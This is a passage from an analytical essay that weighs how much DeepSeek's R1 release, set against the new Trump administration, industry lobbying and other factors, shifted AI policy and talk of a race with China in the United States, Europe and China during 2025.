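Suppose a researcher counts how often members of Congress mention a race with China in December 2024 and again in February 2025, and finds 60 more mentions a month. That increase combines the effects of the new administration, DeepSeek and everything else that happened in between. Even if the count is accurate, the researcher can't tell from the increase alone how much each contributed. The new administration might account for all 60 additional mentions, or none.

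Daily counts of race talk in Congressional Record speeches, press releases or newspaper articles could help separate DeepSeek's effect from that of Trump's inauguration, but only because the reaction to DeepSeek came late. R1 was released on the day of the inauguration, 20 January. If race talk jumped between 20 and 24 January, the most likely causes would be the inauguration and Stargate. A jump on the 27th or 28th would point to DeepSeek and the fall in share prices. Researchers would have to search for words about a race as well as for "DeepSeek", since a new name can become common without anyone changing how they talk about AI.

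Huynh and colleagues counted Bluesky posts by the hour. In ten of the 11 groups with enough data, engagement peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days after their starting point of 27 January. They chose that date because the app had topped the charts, shares had fallen and the press had noticed, so their study can't be used to tell which of the three people were responding to. Across all the groups, weekly posts mentioning DeepSeek fell back to a low, flat level and had not come close to the January peak again by August 2026.

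Another method is to compare the change in something DeepSeek should have affected with the change in something it should not. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) does this for American policy announcements, comparing Chinese with American software projects over the five weeks around each one. The same method could work for speeches. Say the share of AI speeches that mention China rises from 30% to 60%, while the share of speeches about car batteries that do so rises from 30% to 40%. The estimated effect on AI is:

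(60 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 20 percentage points

These figures are invented. A president who talks more about China should affect both subjects, while DeepSeek should affect mainly AI. The 20 points would still include the effect of Stargate, which was also about AI, unless the researcher also used daily counts. Nobody appears to have published such a study of the January 2025 speeches.

### December 2024, Europe and China

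DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough test of whether the technology alone was enough to turn the debate. It accounted for most of the cost savings that later frightened investors, and its report included the famous cost figure, but little happened outside specialist circles when it appeared on 26 December. In the Bluesky study by Huynh and colleagues, physicists, plant scientists and marine biologists did not mention DeepSeek during the quiet period that the study used as a baseline.

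V3 also differed from R1 in that it was not a reasoning model and came out during the holidays, before DeepSeek had released its phone app. The Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* attributes the concern in Congress to V3, R1 and the free app together. That is probably right, though the list should include the fall in share prices, which gave politicians a reason to comment that Monday. Much of this combination was outside DeepSeek's control.

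In Europe, where Trump's election had less direct effect, the turn towards growth also began before R1. In his September 2024 report to the European Commission, Mario Draghi blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. Britain published a plan to expand its use of AI on 13 January 2025, a week before R1. France had chosen "action" over "safety" for its summit's name in 2024, and the organisers hoped to attract investment and make Europe a credible contender in an industry shaped by the United States and China, according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

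Peter Kyle did not cite Chinese competition when he renamed the British institute. His letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025), again attributes the new name to the institute's focus on security risks. Europe is an imperfect comparison because its governments were also trying to stay on good terms with Trump. But officials there were moving in this direction before either Trump or DeepSeek could have influenced them.

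DeepSeek's effect on policy is easier to see in China, which had no change of government that January. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the new era in Chinese AI policy as "triggered by DeepSeek's breakthrough". Chinese officials had noticed the company before Western investors did. Jimmy Goodrich notes in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment* (2025), an interview published by the University of California's institute on global conflict, that Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang at a government meeting on 20 January, the day R1 came out. China also responded with more safety work and some tighter controls, so a strong Chinese model did not push every government towards looser rules.

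### Other explanations

The change of administration explains most of what happened to American safety policy. Trump had promised the repeal, appointed people who disliked regulation and ordered the action plan before DeepSeek was famous. In *7 Implications from the DeepSeek AI Release* (10 February 2025), the centre-left think tank Third Way predicted that support for guardrails might suffer in both parties, partly because of the rivalry with China and partly because of the growing influence among Republicans of people like Marc Andreessen, who consider slowing AI immoral. They would have had that influence without R1. The election does less to explain the sudden alarm among Democrats such as Schumer, though being in opposition may have made them keener to warn that America was losing.

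Industry lobbying was too constant to explain a change that happened in one week, but it helps explain why talk of a race with China continued once DeepSeek was no longer news. In its submission to the White House that March, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, according to Transformer. A group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race that year. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman started a political fund that later raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

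The defeat of SB 1047 in September 2024 had already shown that companies could stop a major safety bill. It probably discouraged advocates and encouraged lobbyists, but California passed a milder law a year later.

American technical progress also mattered. When OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, officials who thought AGI might be close had more reason to care about a lead of a few months. R1 would also have been harder to recognise as an achievement without o1, because people judged it by how nearly it matched that model. But American politicians became frightened when a Chinese company seemed to be catching up, not when OpenAI announced o3.

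Companies building data centres needed electricity, land and permits, which gave them a practical reason to talk about China. On 3 January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, and argued in the same post that America should spread its AI around the world before China did. Microsoft and Meta kept their plans after R1, as Goodrich points out, though a cheap model might have made such spending look wasteful. The industry used DeepSeek as another reason to build.

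Together, these causes explain most of the policies that followed 27 January, but none of them explains why so many people began talking about a Chinese AI company that day.

### How much did DeepSeek change?

DeepSeek almost certainly caused the fall in share prices on 27 January. Taboga warns that other news may have affected the size of the fall, but that news does not explain why Nvidia lost 17% while Meta rose. R1 cost developers $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, which gave investors a clear reason to worry about chip sales.

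R1's release did not change the market for long. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that it ended the assumption that frontier AI needs vast, American-controlled computing "within a single news cycle", but companies did not behave as if it had. Huw Roberts suggested a sensible test in an early 2025 RUSI commentary: if investors kept paying for ever larger systems in pursuit of AGI, DeepSeek would not mark a change of direction. Investors did keep paying. By January 2026, Nvidia's shares had risen 58% since the sell-off, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the reaction a "massive overreaction", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

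Customers were slow to switch as well. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily change models, Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading American laboratories had 64% of usage in the week of R1's release and 62% a year later. Their share then fell to 23% over the next six months, when several Chinese companies had strong models.

DeepSeek very probably sped up and strengthened the turn in rhetoric. The burst of race talk at the end of January came too suddenly, and from too many people in both parties, for the inauguration alone to explain it. But the release mostly reinforced what people already thought. R Street's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3* says that R1 "confirmed what many policymakers and scholars have long suspected" about China. The Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025) says the model did not surprise specialists. It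 is much less certain how much stronger DeepSeek had made race talk by the summer, because nobody has published the daily counts.

In *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, Alice Han writes that the prevailing view around 2018 was that China was beating America in AI. People decided only later that China was far behind, so R1 revived an old fear. Han suggests that historians may decide the real Sputnik moment was in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a human champion at Go and alarmed the Chinese government.

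DeepSeek affected export policy, but not in a consistent direction. It certainly caused the bans on its own products. It also led lawmakers of both parties to demand restrictions on the H20 chip, which Goodrich says was still very good for running models like R1. The government imposed those restrictions in April and agreed to lift them in July. If DeepSeek caused them, that effect lasted three months. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the later loosening mainly to American technology companies' need for foreign markets, but adds that the controls may have spurred Chinese innovation as much as they contained it. DeepSeek was the obvious example of that innovation, so its success may also have helped the case for selling chips to China.

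DeepSeek had the least effect on safety policy, where it mainly supplied a label. On 30 January 2025, Mintz thought R1 might even make Trump less inclined to deregulate, because competing with China could require more government action. Mintz also saw no sign that Congress would pass AI laws any faster. Trump kept to the policy he had promised before the election. The main exception is that the American and British institutes both began testing foreign models in 2025. They might have done so eventually without DeepSeek, but it gave them a Chinese model good enough to be worth testing.
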